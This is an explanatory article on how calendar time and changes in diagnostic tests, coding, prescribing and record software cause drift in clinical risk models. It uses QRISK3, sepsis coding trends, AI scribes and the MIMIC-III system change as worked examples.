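# Calendar Time in Clinical Risk Models: Whether to Use the Date as a Predictor, and How Changes in Diagnosis, Coding and Prescribing Affect Predictions

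## What is a clinical risk model, and what is calendar time in one?

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a patient, called predictors, into a probability of an outcome within a stated period. Predictors include age, a blood test, a past diagnosis or a current prescription, and the outcome could be a stroke within ten years or death within thirty days of an operation. Developers estimate the formula from the records of past patients, often covering many years, and doctors then apply it to new ones. Over those years laboratories adopt new tests, hospitals change their diagnostic codes, doctors prescribe differently, and diseases become more or less common. Calendar time, the date on which someone makes a prediction, can therefore affect how well a model works even when its formula doesn't include a date.

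One such model is QRISK3, which estimates the chance that a person aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease will develop it within ten years. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*, derived it from the records of 7.89 million patients at general practices in England. It has separate equations for men and women, and its predictors include age, ethnic origin, deprivation, blood pressure, cholesterol, body mass index, smoking, family history and a range of diagnoses and treatments. In one worked example, the model estimates a ten-year risk of 11% for a white man of 44 who smokes heavily and has migraine and a raised cholesterol ratio.

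That number affects his treatment. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, advises doctors in its *Recommendations* on cardiovascular disease to offer a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) to people with a QRISK3 score of 10% or more. People below 10% can still have one after an informed discussion, but they are not routinely offered it. The threshold is a policy choice and changes over time. NICE lowered it from 20% to 10% in July 2014, according to *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing* by Pate, Emsley and van Staa. The American guideline of 2026 uses different equations and recommends treatment from 5%, according to *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* by Khan and Eaton.

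The outcome needs as much care as the threshold, because a model can only learn to predict the outcome as it was recorded. For QRISK3, a patient had cardiovascular disease if a code for coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") appeared in the general practice, hospital or death record. The earliest entry set the date of the event. A man whose angina no doctor coded counts as free of cardiovascular disease. About a quarter of the events appeared only in the general practice record, so a change in how family doctors record diagnoses would change which patients count as having the disease.

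### Ranking patients well and getting their risks right

A good risk model has two separate qualities, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Calibration is how well its predicted risks match observed rates.

Suppose a model gives 500 patients a ten-year risk of 4%, 300 a risk of 10% and 200 a risk of 25%. The average risk across the 1,000 patients is 10%, so the model predicts 100 events. Ten years later, 60 patients have had an event, 12 in the lowest-risk group, 18 in the middle group and 30 in the highest.

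The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, or C-statistic. It is the proportion of pairs, each made up of one patient who had the event and one who did not, in which the patient with the event had the higher predicted risk, with ties counted as half. Here there are 60 × 940 = 56,400 such pairs. The patient with the event had the higher predicted risk in 31,884 of them and the same risk in 16,032, so the AUROC is (31,884 + 16,032/2) / 56,400, or 0.71. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

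So the model ranks patients fairly well, but its predicted risks are wrong for everyone. Patients with a predicted risk of 10% had events at a rate of 6%, and those with a predicted risk of 25% had them at a rate of 15%. Multiplying every prediction by 0.6 makes the predicted and observed rates match in all three groups, and the AUROC stays at exactly 0.71 because the order of patients doesn't change. The correction does affect who is offered treatment. With a 10% threshold, doctors would offer statins to 500 patients using the original predictions, but to only 200 using the corrected ones, because the other 300 have a true risk of 6%.

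Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, argue that for this reason a badly calibrated model can be less useful in the clinic than a rival with a lower AUROC. They set out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last:

- Mean calibration compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, here 10% against 6%.
- Weak calibration adds a check on spread. Analysts regress the observed outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks. The resulting slope should be 1, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The intercept, which they estimate with the slope held at 1, should be 0. In the example it is about −0.59, and the minus sign indicates overestimation.
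- Moderate calibration requires that of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 have the event, and likewise at every other level of risk.
- Strong calibration requires the same for every combination of predictor values, which Van Calster and colleagues regard as utopian.

Even a good score leaves much about individual outcomes unexplained. The NICE guideline committee agreed that no available tool very accurately separates people who will have a cardiovascular event from those who will not, but it still recommended QRISK3 to guide decisions based on estimated risk. When a decision rule uses a threshold such as 10%, about 10 in every 100 people with an estimated risk of 10% should go on to have an event within the period the score covers.

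### The clocks in a health record

Time enters a model like QRISK3 in several ways, and they are easy to run together. The formula comes from a Cox model, a standard method for data on how long people remain free of an event:

risk by year t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

The x's are the patient's predictors and the β's are their weights. S₀(t) is the proportion of people with every predictor at its reference value who are still free of the disease after t years.

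Age is one of the x's, fixed at the moment of prediction, and t is the time since the prediction, so changing t gives a risk for each year of follow-up up to the fifteenth. Neither the patient's year of birth nor the calendar date of the prediction is a predictor. A man of 44 with the characteristics above gets a predicted risk of 11% whether he sees his doctor in 2000 or in 2015, as long as the doctor uses the same version of the formula. But the man seen in 2000 was born around 1956 and the man seen in 2015 around 1971. They grew up with different smoking and eating habits, and over the following ten years their doctors would have followed different rules on statins.

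A patient's birth year is the calendar year of the prediction minus the patient's age, so a model that contains any two of these also contains the third. Data alone therefore cannot show how much of a linear change in risk comes from ageing, calendar time or differences between generations. This ambiguity does little harm to predictions for patients who resemble those in the data, but it matters when someone projects the change forward, because the three explanations can imply different future risks.

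A risk formula that contains no date still depends on when its data were collected. Patients entered the QRISK3 study between 1 January 1998 and 31 December 2015, when follow-up ended. Of the 7.89 million patients, 2.14 million had a full ten years of follow-up, and all of them must have entered by the end of 2005. The estimate for the first year after a prediction therefore draws on patients from nearly the whole period, while the estimate for the tenth year draws only on those who entered in the first eight years. S₀(t) combines data from different calendar years, in a mix that varies with t.

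Calendar time also includes both secular trends and seasons. A secular trend is a long-run rise or fall in the rate of an outcome across years, such as a gradual decline in heart disease. A seasonal pattern repeats every year, as influenza does each winter. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, list seasonality as a recurring change, alongside gradual, incremental and abrupt ones, and cite the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of how quickly things can shift. Season hardly affects a ten-year risk, since every patient's ten years contain ten winters, but it may matter a good deal in a model of death within thirty days of admission. A model trained on several years of records has data from several Januaries to inform its predictions for the next one, but no data from the coming year to show how the trend will continue.

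### Three ways the data can change

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, write that every prediction model has an expiration date, though usually an implicit one. Models go out of date because patients grow older, treatments improve, doctors measure and record things differently, and baseline risks change. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, sort the causes into changes in patients, in clinical practice and in administration. Administrative changes include new record systems and coding rules.

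Whatever the cause, its effect on a model takes one of three forms, or a mixture of them. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, define them formally. Let X stand for the predictors and Y for the outcome, and take a simple model for the log-odds of the event:

log-odds of Y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₖxₖ

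The *mix of patients* changes when the distribution of X changes but the probability of Y given X does not. For example, if young families move into a new housing estate and join a practice, the average risk among its patients falls. The *rate of the outcome* changes, in the strict sense, when β₀ changes, so that patients with the same predictors have more or fewer events than before. Better emergency care would have roughly this effect on a model of mortality if it cut deaths after a heart attack by the same factor at every age. The *relation between predictors and outcome* changes when one of the other β's changes. In QRISK3, a man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, has about 2.4 times the event rate of a similar man without it. If doctors began giving nearly all such patients anticoagulants, which prevent many of those strokes, the diagnosis would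 carry less extra risk and 2.4 would be too high.

The example of 1,000 patients shows how different these changes look to an outside observer. The model is the same throughout the table, and its predictions are exactly right in the first row.

| What has changed | Patients at 4%, 10% and 25% predicted risk | Events predicted | Events that occur | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500, 300, 200 | 100 | 20 + 30 + 50 = 100 | 0.72 |
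| Mix of patients | 700, 200, 100 | 73 | 28 + 20 + 25 = 73 | 0.69 |
| Rate of the outcome | 500, 300, 200 | 100 | 12 + 18 + 30 = 60 | 0.71 |
| Relation of predictors to outcome | 500, 300, 200 | 100 | 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 | 0.62 |

The overall event rate alone doesn't show whether the predictions are still correct. It falls to about 7% both when the mix of patients changes and when the relation changes, but in the first case every prediction remains correct, while in the second the highest-risk group has lost most of its extra risk. The AUROC can also mislead. It falls slightly when the mix changes, though the predictions are still correct, because a population with fewer high-risk patients is harder to rank. When the rate changes, the AUROC barely changes, though every prediction is too high.

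A change in the mix of patients can still make predictions less accurate. Elayan and colleagues (2025) point out that a formula estimated from limited data is most accurate for the kinds of patient who were common in those data, so if a practice's patients grow older, more of its predictions may come from the part of the model estimated from the fewest records.

Machine-learning researchers use different terms for much the same changes. Guo and colleagues use "covariate shift" for a change in the mix of patients and "concept shift" for a change in the link between predictors and outcome. They use "prior probability shift" only when the disease produces the predictors, as pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray. In such cases, the disease may become rarer while its appearance in those who have it stays the same.

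Drift is change over calendar time that makes an old model fit new patients less well. If only the overall rate has changed, recalibration is enough. Developers adjust the model's overall level, and if necessary its spread, to newer data and leave the predictor weights alone. If the weights themselves have changed, developers need to refit the model by estimating all its parameters again. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, an intensive-care study, calls the first situation "level drift" and the second "structural drift".

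### Telling the model the date, or updating it

Developers can respond to drift by adding a year term, which makes calendar time a predictor in one of several mathematical forms, so that the formula itself includes the trend. They can also leave the date out and update the model as new records arrive. QRISK's developers took this second approach with the previous version, QRISK2, which they recalibrated every year. According to Hippisley-Cox and colleagues, they did this because smoking and body mass index had changed, cardiovascular disease was becoming less common, and links to hospital records had improved the capture of events. The fall in disease lowers the recorded rate, while better capture raises it. Both yearly recalibration and a year term would adjust for the net effect without separating the two causes.

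A year term can adjust the risk of a patient seen next year only if someone assumes how the trend will continue beyond the data, and a trend caused by better record linkage may stop once the linkage is complete. Updating the model doesn't require this assumption, but it does require recent outcomes, and for a ten-year risk the newest patients with complete follow-up entered the records ten years ago. Developers can also do both by refitting a model every year with the date among its predictors. Whether to include the date, rely on updating or do both depends on how large the drift is, what causes it, and whether the date improves predictions in tests on later patients, with no information from the future leaking into the tests.

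## How do changes in tests, coding and prescribing alter the data a model learns from?

Changes in tests, coding and prescribing can alter a hospital's data even when the health of its patients stays the same. The effect on a model depends on whether the affected item is a predictor or part of the outcome. A heart attack is part of the outcome in QRISK3, but a past heart attack is a predictor in a model of death after surgery. If hospitals begin to diagnose heart attacks more readily, QRISK3 will predict too few events, while the surgical model may give too much weight to a diagnosis that now includes milder cases.

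### More sensitive tests

Doctors diagnose a heart attack from the patient's history, an electrocardiogram and a rise or fall in the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The blood test is therefore part of the definition of the disease. High-sensitivity tests measure very low concentrations precisely, so doctors can use a lower threshold. According to *High-sensitivity troponin in the evaluation of patients with suspected acute coronary syndrome*, the report of a large trial, the international definition puts that threshold at the 99th centile of a normal reference population and suggests separate values for men and women.

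*Assessment and classification of patients with myocardial injury and infarction* covers 2,165 patients with raised troponin, whatever their presenting complaint, at a hospital centre that had moved to a more sensitive test, though not yet a high-sensitivity one. Of these patients, 54% had a type 1 infarction, the classic heart attack in which a clot forms on a damaged artery wall. Another 20% had a type 2 infarction, in which the heart runs short of oxygen for some other reason, such as a very fast heartbeat, and 24% had myocardial injury, meaning raised troponin without an infarction. Lowering the test's threshold more than doubled the number of patients with type 2 infarction or injury.

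High-sensitivity troponin tests seem to continue the pattern. *Widespread Introduction of a High-Sensitivity Troponin Assay* cites research linking them to a larger share of emergency patients with raised troponin.

Where heart attack is the outcome, the main effect is a higher recorded rate, but the increase differs between groups. Among patients aged 75 and over, type 2 infarction and injury were together more common than type 1, so a hospital that codes many of these cases as heart attacks will add more events among older patients than younger ones. Separate thresholds for men and women similarly add events among women, because their threshold is lower. The model's weights for age and sex then change along with the overall rate.

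When a past heart attack is a predictor, the direction of the error is harder to determine. Patients with small type 1 infarctions that the old test missed probably have a better outlook than earlier patients with the same label, partly because they now get treatment. *Cardiac Biomarkers and the Diagnosis of Myocardial Infarction in Women* reports that repeat infarctions and deaths halved among patients with small, previously unrecognised rises in troponin. But patients whose troponin is raised for other reasons continued to do badly after the threshold fell. They have less heart damage but are often seriously ill with something else. A label that mixes the two groups could come to predict a lower risk of another heart attack and a higher risk of death from other causes.

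Better tests can also move patients between stages of a disease they already have. Suppose seven people have the same cancer, four at an early stage and three at a late one. A new scanner finds that one of the early-stage patients, who will live five years, has a small deposit elsewhere in the body, so doctors reclassify that patient as late-stage.

| | Early-stage survival, years | Average | Late-stage survival, years | Average |
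|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 10, 9, 8, 5 | 8 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| New scanner | 10, 9, 8 | 9 | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 2.75 |

Average survival rises at both stages, though nobody lives longer and the average for all seven people stays at 5.4 years. This is stage migration, also called the Will Rogers phenomenon. It happens whenever the people who move have a worse outlook than the group they leave and a better one than the group they join.

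Stage is usually a predictor in cancer models, so stage migration changes the relation between predictor and outcome. A model that learned the old averages would predict 8 years of survival for each of the three remaining early-stage patients and 2 for each of the four late-stage ones. Its predictions would be too low at both stages and would average 4.6 years, when the true average is 5.4. A model trained with the new scanner and used in a hospital with an old one would make predictions that are too high, averaging 6.3 years.

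Stage can also shift because patients arrive with more advanced disease. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (Çınar and Adalı, 2026) uses "stage migration" in this looser sense. Among 133,306 Americans with lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, the share with stage IV disease at diagnosis was 47.4% in 2018–2019 and 47.9% in 2020–2021, when the pandemic disrupted care. If the difference reflects later diagnosis, only the mix of patients has changed, and a model that includes stage could remain correct. The percentages alone don't show whether patients came later or scanners improved. Treatment delays changed more. The share of patients who waited more than 90 days for treatment rose from 10.2% in 2018–2019 to 14.5% in 2022–2023, and if waiting shortens lives, patients at the same stage now have a worse outlook.

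### Coding habits: the case of sepsis

Sepsis, organ failure caused by the body's response to infection, has no single test, so its recorded frequency depends heavily on whether doctors recognise it and coders enter it. Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, counted sepsis in two ways across 7.8 million adult admissions from 2009 to 2014. One count used billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. The other applied the same clinical rule every year, requiring a blood culture, usually at least four days of new antibiotics, and a sign of acute organ failure, such as the start of mechanical ventilation.

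Sepsis rose by 10.3% a year when measured by billing codes and by 0.6% a year by the clinical rule, an increase the researchers could not distinguish from no change. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of about 63% and 3%.

Coding became more complete between 2009 and 2014, as the share of patients meeting the clinical rule who also received a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. This 22% relative increase is too small to explain the whole gap, so hospitals must also have given the code to many more patients who did not meet the rule. Rhee and colleagues think better recognition, including of less severe cases, probably explains the difference.

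Counting milder cases also makes the disease look less deadly. The in-hospital death rate fell by 7.0% a year among patients with a sepsis code and by 3.3% a year among those who met the clinical rule. Even the smaller fall may have little to do with better survival. Discharges of sepsis patients to hospices rose by 6.3% a year, and the combined rate of death or hospice discharge fell by only 1.3% a year, which was not statistically significant. Deaths in hospital can therefore become less common because more dying patients leave before they die.

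Changes in testing had a similar effect. Rhee and colleagues left lactate, a blood marker that rises in severe illness, out of their main trend analysis because doctors were measuring it more and more often. When they included it, sepsis appeared to rise by 3.5% a year and its mortality to fall by 5.0%. Their rule treated a missing result as normal, as many risk models do, so extra tests could only move patients from normal to abnormal. As testing increases, the group with "raised lactate" comes to include people who are less ill, and the group without it loses some of its sicker members, as in stage migration.

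The clinical rule also makes errors. When doctors reviewed 510 records in full, the rule had found about 70% of the true cases and the billing codes about 32%. Roughly a quarter to a third of the patients flagged by each method did not have sepsis. The rule also depends on treatment decisions, such as starting drugs to raise blood pressure, and these can change over time. Its advantage for studying trends is that it does not depend on anyone writing "sepsis" in the record.

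Codes can also miss a rise. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, which covers 2009 to 2018, sepsis rose 2.8% a year in clinical data but fell 4.0% a year in explicit codes. A modeller who knew only the American result would have corrected the Hong Kong codes in the wrong direction. Coded rates can also be far off in a single year. *Estimating Sepsis Incidence Using Administrative Data and Clinical Medical Record Review* puts sepsis at 4.1% of hospital patients in 2019 by record review and 1.0% by explicit codes.

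The American trend raises the outcome rate for a model that predicts coded sepsis. If nothing else changed, a model trained on 2009 codes would predict about 61 cases for every 100 that hospitals coded in 2014. In a model that uses coded sepsis to predict death, the same trend weakens the association between the code and death.

### Paying for diagnoses

Payment rules can give hospitals, insurers and family doctors a reason to record more diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, older Americans can choose a private insurance plan in place of the government's own Medicare. The government pays each plan a fixed sum per member and raises it for members whose recorded diagnoses indicate higher expected costs. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) note in *Policy brief* that home health assessments and reviews of old charts raise members' risk scores, and that the government already reduces payments to allow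 for this. Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations of fraudulent coding, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*.

American hospitals have a similar incentive, because a secondary diagnosis can move an admission into a higher-paying group. Since 2004, the UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid general practices partly for keeping registers of patients with listed conditions and for monitoring them. Chronic kidney disease, one of QRISK3's predictors, joined the list in 2006, which gave practices a reason to look for mild cases and code them. Dai and colleagues suggest that payment differences may be smaller in English primary care than in the United States.

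A payment rule of this kind mostly changes the predictors, which in turn changes their relation to the outcome. Even if every new code is correct, coding more people with mild kidney disease lowers the average risk of the coded group. It also slightly lowers the average risk of everyone else, because the newly coded people were a little less healthy than those who remain uncoded.

### Do AI documentation tools add diagnoses?

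Since about 2023, many doctors have used AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Other tools read the record and propose billing codes. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that the share of surveyed clinicians who use AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. It also reports that the effect on spending is uncertain and that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy.

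The most direct evidence that scribes add diagnoses comes from two reports that Dai and colleagues cite. Riverside Health in Virginia recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit of the kind that raise Medicare Advantage payments, and Texas Oncology went from 3.0 to 4.1 documented diagnoses per visit. Both results come from health systems that had adopted the tools, and Riverside's appeared on the website of the company that sells its scribe, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect elsewhere. Dai and colleagues add that extra diagnoses often reflect details that busy doctors used to leave out. That matters for judging whether a bill is fair, but the change still affects a risk model, because when doctors start recording a diagnosis they used to omit in mild cases, patients with that diagnosis in their records are less sick on average.

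*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), a study by insurers, examines admissions that Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans paid for between April 2022 and March 2025, focusing on anaemia from blood loss after childbirth. In hospitals where coding of this diagnosis grew by at least 30%, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the share with the code barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with an especially steep rise and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the condition.

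These figures are good evidence that the code changed its meaning in some hospitals, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the change. Wennberg and colleagues selected the high-growth hospitals by their growth, and those hospitals began with about half the rate of the others, so some may have been catching up after years of under-recording. The researchers also did not measure which hospitals used which tools, and inferred AI's role from the timing. BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* says that the hospitals reviewed, or their suppliers, had publicly disclosed AI use. But Wennberg and colleagues cite a survey of 43 non-profit hospitals in autumn 2024 in which 60% were testing or using AI scribes, so having one did little to distinguish a hospital from others.

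Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) found a different result when they compared individual visits in *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*. They compared about 5,000 annual check-ups that used an AI scribe with three groups of similar size: visits with a human scribe, visits in the same period with no scribe, and visits from the year before. AI-scribed notes were much longer than unscribed ones and described more psychiatric symptoms, yet doctors entered a depression code in 9% of the AI-scribed visits, against 11–12% in the other groups. The scribe may not be responsible, because slightly fewer patients in the AI group had a past depression code and the doctors who took up scribes early may differ from their colleagues. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that longer notes always lead to more codes. A model that uses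 notes could drift in the opposite direction from one that uses codes over the same months.

Most of the public argument over AI-assisted coding concerns money rather than diagnoses. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports that a newer Blue Cross study attributes $942 million in extra costs through 2025 to AI-assisted coding. The companies that make the tools blame the billing system, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). The American Hospital Association argues in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that new coding guidelines have also increased the reporting of severe diagnoses.

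Studies of billed work do find increases, but they don't count diagnoses:

- Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, used the gradual introduction of a scribe across a large hospital network and found about 20% more billed work per doctor per month, from more appointments and more complex ones. They attribute the added complexity to care that doctors actually delivered. A fuller note can also justify a higher code for the same visit, however, and the billing figures alone can't separate the two.
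- Researchers at UCSF, the University of California, San Francisco, found that doctors who adopted scribes billed 5.8% more work but saw only 2.8% more patients, which implies about 3% more billed work per visit.
- Trilliant Health, a data company, found that six health systems using scribes billed a growing share of visits at high levels between 2018 and 2024. It had no comparison group, and the rules for choosing those levels changed in 2021.

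There is reasonable evidence that scribes increase what doctors write and bill, but only limited evidence that they increase the number of coded diagnoses. Anyone training a model on records from 2023 onwards would benefit from checking each important code separately, by hospital if possible, because in the insurers' data the change was very large in some hospitals and almost absent in others.

### Prescriptions that come to mean something else

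A prescription shows that a doctor thought the patient needed the drug, and that the patient may now benefit from it. The doctor's judgement often matters more for prediction. People on statins tend to have more heart attacks than people who aren't, because doctors give statins to those at high risk. If doctors begin to offer a drug to a wider group, a prescription becomes a weaker sign of the patient's risk.

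Of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example, 500 have a ten-year risk of 4%, 300 have a risk of 10% and 200 have a risk of 25%. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone at or above the treatment threshold takes a statin. Under England's old threshold of 20%, the 200 patients on statins have an average risk of 25% and the other 800 an average of 6.25%. When the threshold falls to 10%, 500 patients take statins, with an average risk of 16%, and the other 500 have an average of 4%. Both averages have fallen by 36%, though no individual's risk has changed yet. A model trained under the old threshold with statin use as its only predictor would now predict 156 events where 100 would occur.

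The error would be smaller in practice, because real models also contain age, cholesterol and other predictors that account for part of the difference, and many eligible people never take the drug. QRISK3's developers avoided this problem by leaving out people who were already taking statins, but prescribing still affected who remained. In the example, the average risk of the untreated falls from 6.25% to 4% when the threshold changes, which alters the mix of patients a model can learn from.

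The drug also works. If statins prevented a quarter of the events among the 300 newly treated patients, they would have 22.5 events instead of 30, and the total would fall from 100 to 92.5. A model that had been exactly right would now overestimate risk, but only for the middle group, whose true risk would be 7.5% rather than 10%. Wider treatment therefore lowers the overall event rate and can also change the weights of the predictors that determine who gets treated. (Treatment that starts after the prediction raises a further question, about which risk the model should estimate.)

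The direction of the error can differ between drugs. SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar by making the kidneys excrete glucose, were first used to treat type 2 diabetes. From about 2020, regulators also approved them for heart failure and then for chronic kidney disease, including in people without diabetes. In a model trained on the earlier prescriptions to predict hospital admission for heart failure, these drugs would serve as a marker of diabetes. Many later users already have heart failure, and the model will underestimate their risk unless it includes that diagnosis as a separate predictor.

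GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite, also began as diabetes treatments but are now widely used for weight loss. Their newer users include many younger people with normal blood sugar, and an older model would assign these people some of the risk that goes with diabetes. The change can also affect the outcome, because some studies identify diabetes partly from prescriptions for drugs that lower blood sugar. Unless these studies update their definition, they will count people who take a GLP-1 drug only to lose weight as having diabetes. People who buy the drug privately may not appear in the prescribing record, so the group without a recorded prescription may now include some users.

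The table gives the error to expect from a model trained before each change and used after it, if nothing else changes at the same time.

| Change | What it alters | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive troponin test, with heart attack as the outcome | Outcome: more recorded cases, especially among older people | Risk too low |
| More sensitive troponin test, with past heart attack as a predictor | Relation: the label covers different patients | Risk of another heart attack probably too high; risk of death uncertain |
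| Better scans that find hidden spread of a cancer | Relation between stage and survival | Risk of death too high at both stages |
| More lactate tests, with raised lactate as a predictor | Predictor and its relation to the outcome | Risk too high with or without a raised result |
| Readier coding of sepsis, with sepsis as the outcome | Outcome: more recorded cases | Risk too low |
| Readier coding of sepsis, with death after coded sepsis as the outcome | Relation: the code covers milder cases | Risk too high |
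| More dying patients discharged to hospices, with death in hospital as the outcome | Outcome: fewer recorded deaths | Risk too high |
| Payment or software that prompts the coding of mild disease | Predictor and its relation to the outcome | Risk too high, mainly for patients with the code |
| Statins offered at a lower risk, with the prescription as a predictor | Relation: users and non-users both have lower average risk | Risk too high in both groups |
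| SGLT2 inhibitors prescribed for heart failure | Relation: the drug no longer implies diabetes alone | Risk of heart failure admission too low for new users |
| GLP-1 drugs prescribed for weight loss | Relation, and the outcome if prescriptions define diabetes | Risk too high for new users as a predictor; too low if they count as new cases of diabetes |
| Effective preventive treatment for more people | Rate of the outcome, and weights of the predictors that guide treatment | Risk too high |

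## What happens to a model when the record system or the code set is replaced?

Replacing a hospital's software or a country's diagnostic codes can remove a model's inputs. For example, new software may store heart rate under a different identifier, so a model built on the old identifier no longer receives it, even if the patients and their treatment stay the same.

### An intensive-care unit changes its software

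MIMIC-III is a public database of patients treated in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. To protect privacy, its curators moved each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, so most researchers can't tell whether a patient was treated in 2002 or 2011. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the true year of care under a special agreement and tested one type of model in *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018). They extended the work to four types in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019).

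The researchers used each patient's first intensive care stay if the patient was over 15 and stayed at least 36 hours, which gave 21,877 stays. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict whether the patient would die in the unit and whether the stay would last more than three days. Of the patients, 7.4% died in the unit and 47% stayed more than three days. The inputs were seven indicators of sex and race and hourly averages of 181 laboratory results and vital signs. More than 90% of the hourly values were missing because staff measure most things only occasionally. The researchers filled the gaps by carrying the last measurement forward. For each hour, they also recorded whether staff had measured each item and how long it had been since the last measurement.

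In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, CareVue, with another called MetaVision, which stored every bedside measurement under a new identifier. Heart rate moved from item 211 to item 220045. Two patients with the same heart rate, one treated before the change and one after it, therefore look quite different in the raw data:

| Patient | Item 211 | Item 220045 | Grouped "heart rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
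| Treated in 2007, 120 beats a minute | 120 | empty | 120 |
| Treated in 2010, 120 beats a minute | empty | 120 | 120 |

The last column shows the remedy that Nestor and colleagues proposed. They compared four ways of representing the 181 measurements:

- *Raw items* kept a separate column for each identifier.
- *Principal component analysis* compressed the raw columns into 68 weighted combinations that preserve as much of the variation as possible.
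- *Concept matching* used software to link each item's written description to entries in a large medical vocabulary, and merged items that shared an entry.
- *Clinical groups* relied on expert judgement. The researchers sorted the 181 items into 68 groups by hand, converted each group to a common unit and averaged the values. One group combined three MetaVision measures of blood glucose, from a finger stick, from serum and from whole blood.

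They fed each representation to a logistic regression, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and an LSTM (a neural network that processes the hours in order). They also tested a GRU-D, a similar network designed for irregular measurements, on every representation except the principal components, which have no missing values.

Each model was trained in four ways. The first ignored the year and split patients at random, as most studies of MIMIC-III do. The second trained the model once, on data from 2001–2002, and tested it on every later year. The third and fourth retrained the model for each test year from 2003, one using only the previous year's data and the other using data from all earlier years.

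### The drop in 2008

The table shows how well each model predicted death when the researchers refitted it every year on all earlier records. The largest drop is the AUROC in the first test year minus the lowest AUROC in any later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, clinical groups | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, clinical groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
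| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw items, performance fell sharply after the 2008 change even though the models were refitted every year, because the records available when the new system arrived came almost entirely from the old one. Training on the previous year alone did not prevent the drop either. Most of the models recovered slowly, and only the GRU-D began to improve after about two years of MetaVision data.

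The random forest's AUROC for length of stay dropped less, by 0.10 with raw items and 0.03 with clinical groups. It had less room to drop because it averaged only 0.67 with raw items.

The automatic representations did less well than the clinical groups. Principal components consistently scored below the raw items, which makes sense because a weighted combination of empty columns contains no more information than the columns themselves. Concept matching helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat but did not help the random forest or the LSTM recover.

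The year-blind test, which divided patients at random and so put some MetaVision patients in the training set, hid most of this drop in performance. With raw items, the random forest scored 0.82 on that test but averaged only 0.76 across the test years. The standard deviation was 0.02 in the random test and 0.13 across the years, so some years were much worse than the average. With items combined into clinical groups, the model scored 0.86 on the random test and averaged 0.85 across the years.

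### Why grouping works and a year term would not

A logistic regression on raw items has the form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + β₁ × (item 211) + β₂ × (item 220045) + …

Before the switch, item 220045 is empty for every patient, so β₂ cannot be estimated from those data. After it, item 211 is empty for every patient and is filled in with the same value, so β₁ adds the same amount to everyone's risk. The same happens with every other measurement that moved to a new item number, which leaves the model little except sex and race to tell patients apart.

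A random forest fails in a similar way. Its trees cannot split patients on item 220045, which never varied in training, and every split on item 211 sends all the new patients down the same branch. If the forest began near its year-blind score of 0.82, a drop of 0.29 would leave it at about 0.53, barely better than chance.

Grouping replaces the two columns with one, so a weight estimated from CareVue patients applies directly to MetaVision patients. It also leaves fewer gaps, since a patient with a finger-stick glucose but no serum glucose now has a value in the glucose column. The share of empty hourly values fell from over 90% to 78%. Having fewer gaps probably explains part of the gain in average AUROC, because grouping also helped in the year-blind test, where it raised the logistic regression's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85. The smaller drop after 2008 is better evidence than the average gain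 that grouping protects a model from a change of system.

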